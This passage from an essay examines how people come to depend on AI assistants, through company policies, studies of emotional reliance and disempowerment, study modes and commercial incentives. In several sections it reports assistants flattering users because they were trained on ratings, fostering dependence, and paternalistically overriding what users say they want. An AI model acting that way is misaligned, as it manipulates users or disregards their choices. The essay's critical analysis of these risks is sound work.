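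A user might also endorse her reliance on an assistant without knowing that the company plans to replace the model in the spring. Anthropic's test is whether reliance suits the user, but the company determines whether the help will still be available next year. Many people's reliance on GPT-4o would have met that test the day before OpenAI retired the model.

### Problems with asking what people would endorse

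People can't weigh effects of reliance that they haven't noticed. The Turkish students who learned less with a plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so many of them would presumably have endorsed using it. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that this problem could reinforce itself, because people who lose the skill and motivation to solve problems alone may also get worse at judging when to trust the AI.

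A defender of the test could reply that the standard is what a well-informed person would endorse. This is a better standard, but applying it requires information that often doesn't exist, since nobody has measured how using an assistant for ten years affects someone's budgeting. Daniel could at least learn how he himself is doing by occasionally going a week without help.

People also use chatbots in ways they don't endorse. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, one young adult knew that the chatbot's answers wouldn't help them later but used it anyway "to just get it over with". Another turned to chatbots too quickly, despite knowing it would probably be better to do the work themselves. Anthropic's test gives a sensible result in both cases, but an assistant couldn't reach that result without being told about these misgivings, because the conversation would look like any other request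 for an answer.

OpenAI gives the example of a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI counts both simply ordering the cake and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would rather wait a little before deciding.

This is a good answer, but the case is fairly easy because the user had set the rule in advance. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model how to handle difficult cases. If Daniel had never mentioned wanting to budget, and the assistant knew about his injury only because he once asked about headaches, it would have to guess whether he was trying to recover the skill or had happily given it up.

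Such guesses can easily become patronising. Many disabled people have spent years with professionals who thought they knew what was good for them, and the idea of dignity of risk was partly a response to that. An autistic woman who has an assistant soften her emails may have been told all her life to try harder with her tone. If the assistant suggests that she write the next one herself, it repeats that advice and, by appealing to what she "would endorse on reflection", attributes it to her. OpenAI warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

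The most practical reply is for the assistant to ask the woman once whether she wants to practise writing these emails or just wants them written, and to remember her answer. If she says "just write them", it should stop raising the subject. The current Spec supports this by telling the model to carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations, so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred.

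A user's answer about whether to practise a task or have it done for them can go out of date. Someone who declines to practise in the month after a stroke may feel differently a few months later. A reminder every six months, with an option to turn it off permanently, would deal with most of this. The answer should also apply only to the task it was about, because someone who never wants to write another email may still care about doing her own accounts. The timing of the question matters too, because late at night before a deadline, nearly everyone will choose to have the work done for them.

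### Measuring emotional reliance

Companies need to measure reliance to check whether their rules work, and so far they have mostly measured emotional reliance. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025. In one, OpenAI ran automated checks for emotional content on more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional use was rare, and a small group of heavy users accounted for much of it.

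The other was a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues with 981 people, who sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At first, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence more than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

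The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. All participants had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

OpenAI later made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and that the company trained its model to discourage people from becoming exclusively attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so that would be about 1.2 million people. In difficult test conversations,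 OpenAI's new model gave acceptable replies 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous one.

OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such estimates a lot because the cases are so rare. If its detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, those mistakes would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI also defined what counts as an acceptable reply and did the scoring itself. The rise from 50% to 97% therefore shows that the model met the company's own standard more often, but not that users became less attached.

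None of this measures practical dependence well, and some of the questionnaires could count it as emotional dependence. One emotional dependence scale, which the young adults' study also used, includes the item "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available". Anne would have to agree, because she can't read her post without one. This would raise her emotional dependence score even if she felt nothing for the app.

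### Scoring conversations for learning and disempowerment

Some benchmarks test whether models support a user's own abilities. One language model writes hundreds of requests and simulates the users, and a second grades the assistant's replies on, for example, whether they encourage learning, ask clarifying questions or keep suitable social boundaries. Assistants have done only moderately well, with large differences between companies.

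A high score for encouraging learning is good for Daniel, but it could be bad for Anne if a company trained its model to raise the score and the model began to coach everyone. The people who build these tests accept that some users could reasonably prefer a lower-scoring assistant. A fairer benchmark would include people who have said they don't want to learn, and would penalize an assistant that taught them anyway. It would also need to run for longer than one conversation, because fading takes weeks.

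Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) summarises *Who's in Charge?*, the analysis that found people compulsively consulting a chatbot about routine decisions. The researchers used an automated system to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that the AI might be distorting people's beliefs, their values, or how they acted on those values.

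Severe cases were rare. The potential for seriously distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and for seriously distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, appearing in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. Signs of severe dependence, such as a user who couldn't get through the day without Claude, appeared in about one in 2,500.

These are rates of potential harm, because the researchers could rarely see what happened after a conversation ended. They probably also miss a lot of ordinary dependence. Anne's conversations consist of photographs of envelopes and short answers, and she has no reason to tell the app how much she needs it. But someone who has used Claude twice and jokes that she can't live without it might be counted as dependent.

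Users rated conversations with the potential for disempowerment more favourably than others. But some users sent a partner or relative a message in Claude's words and then regretted it, and some of them said they should have followed their own intuition. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that someone had acted in this way. A thumbs-up straight after an answer is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they think a week later.

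### How young adults describe their own dependence

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* started from what users themselves mean by dependence. Between June and August 2025, the researchers, half of whom work at Microsoft, gave an online questionnaire to 290 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI.

They described using chatbots constantly and for almost everything, often to save time. Many also handed over part of their thinking, such as learning for a course, deciding where to eat or working out how they felt. One said they struggled to make a decision without talking to a chatbot first. Another felt almost helpless without one, despite knowing they could learn new things alone.

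Dependent users differed most clearly from other users in how often they turned to a chatbot, typically several times a day rather than several times a week. Session length didn't differ significantly. Some American states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use, but someone who asks 40 quick questions a day would never see it. It is less clear that frequent use is a good warning sign of dependence, since Anne also asks many short questions a day and has no better option.

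The researchers also asked how 15 features of chatbot design affected people's use. Dependent users clearly differed from others on only one, how the chatbot validates or supports the user's thoughts and feelings. Dependent users typically said this had somewhat increased their use, while others said it had made no difference. Very few dependent users used chatbots for companionship, so validation may matter even to people who mostly want help with work.

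This is a correlation between two self-reports. Someone who already depends on a chatbot may notice its encouragement more, and people may not notice other features that affect them. The researchers used a strict significance threshold because they ran many comparisons, and they could have missed weaker influences as a result. They also recruited partly through a newsletter for interns, who may feel more pressure than most people to work quickly.

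On average, the 74 dependent users scored on the "disagree" side of existing AI dependence scales. They typically disagreed even with "I rely too much on AI chatbots". The researchers conclude that the scales don't fit people's experience. Many of these people may instead have felt dependent without thinking their dependence was excessive, which is the kind of reliance Anthropic's test allows. But others described feeling inadequate or losing skills, and an average score doesn't separate the two groups.

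### Study modes and whether people leave them on

Companies have built features for people who want to learn. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks the user's understanding before going on. This approach is consistent with the Turkish trial, in which hints did less harm than answers. Google and Anthropic offer similar modes. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude, which might help them notice a habit they hadn't chosen.

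A user can turn study mode off in the middle of a problem, when it is most annoying and probably most useful. No company seems to have published figures on how many people leave it on. The best available hint comes from Shen and Tamkin's early pilot, in which many of the people who were supposed to program without AI used it anyway. They were paid participants who hadn't asked for the restriction, so people who choose a study mode may well be more likely to keep it on.

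The feature also suits coursework more than daily life. Daniel wants to practise subtracting his bills, but he doesn't want a guiding question when he asks what a word on his electricity bill means. A separate setting for each skill would work better for him than one for the whole conversation. Like the user who asked for help with impulsive desserts, he might also want a short delay before the setting turns off. A company could offer this without deciding which skills he should keep.

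### What companies gain from more use

A company that shows advertisements earns more when people spend longer in its app. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said it didn't optimise for time spent in the app. A subscriber, by contrast, usually pays the same however many messages she sends, and each message costs the company money to answer, so the company mainly wants her not to cancel. Someone who can't plan her week without the assistant is very unlikely to cancel, even if she uses it only once a week.

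Training could lead an assistant to encourage dependence even if nobody at the company wants that. Training a model on the answers people rate highly tends to reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. In Anthropic's analysis, people gave higher ratings to conversations that could undermine their judgement. A company may tell its assistant to encourage only the reliance users would endorse on reflection, yet train it on thousands of ratings that people gave without reflecting. Anthropic tells Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone is, but an outsider can't easily check whether such instructions influence an assistant more than the ratings do.

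Companies sometimes act against this incentive. On the day it released the new Spec, OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to people on the free and cheapest plans and those who weren't signed in, but not to the main model for subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. If validation feeds dependence, users who got the change should now be at slightly less risk of it, and OpenAI could test this by comparing how often the two groups come back.

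The companies' newer products may make the skills rule harder to apply. In September 2026 OpenAI described "dots", agents that run all the time and take on continuing responsibility for parts of a person's life. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promises users more time for the things they care about and says they can set their own rules for what a dot may do. This could be very welcome to Tom, who would rather spend his mornings at work than doing up his buttons.

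Under OpenAI's rule, the model should explain the trade-off when Daniel's request conflicts with a skill he wants to build. But if a dot already pays his bills and watches his balance, he never makes the request, so nothing prompts the explanation. He would have to think of setting a rule that leaves the weekly budget to him, and his injury may have made that kind of planning difficult.
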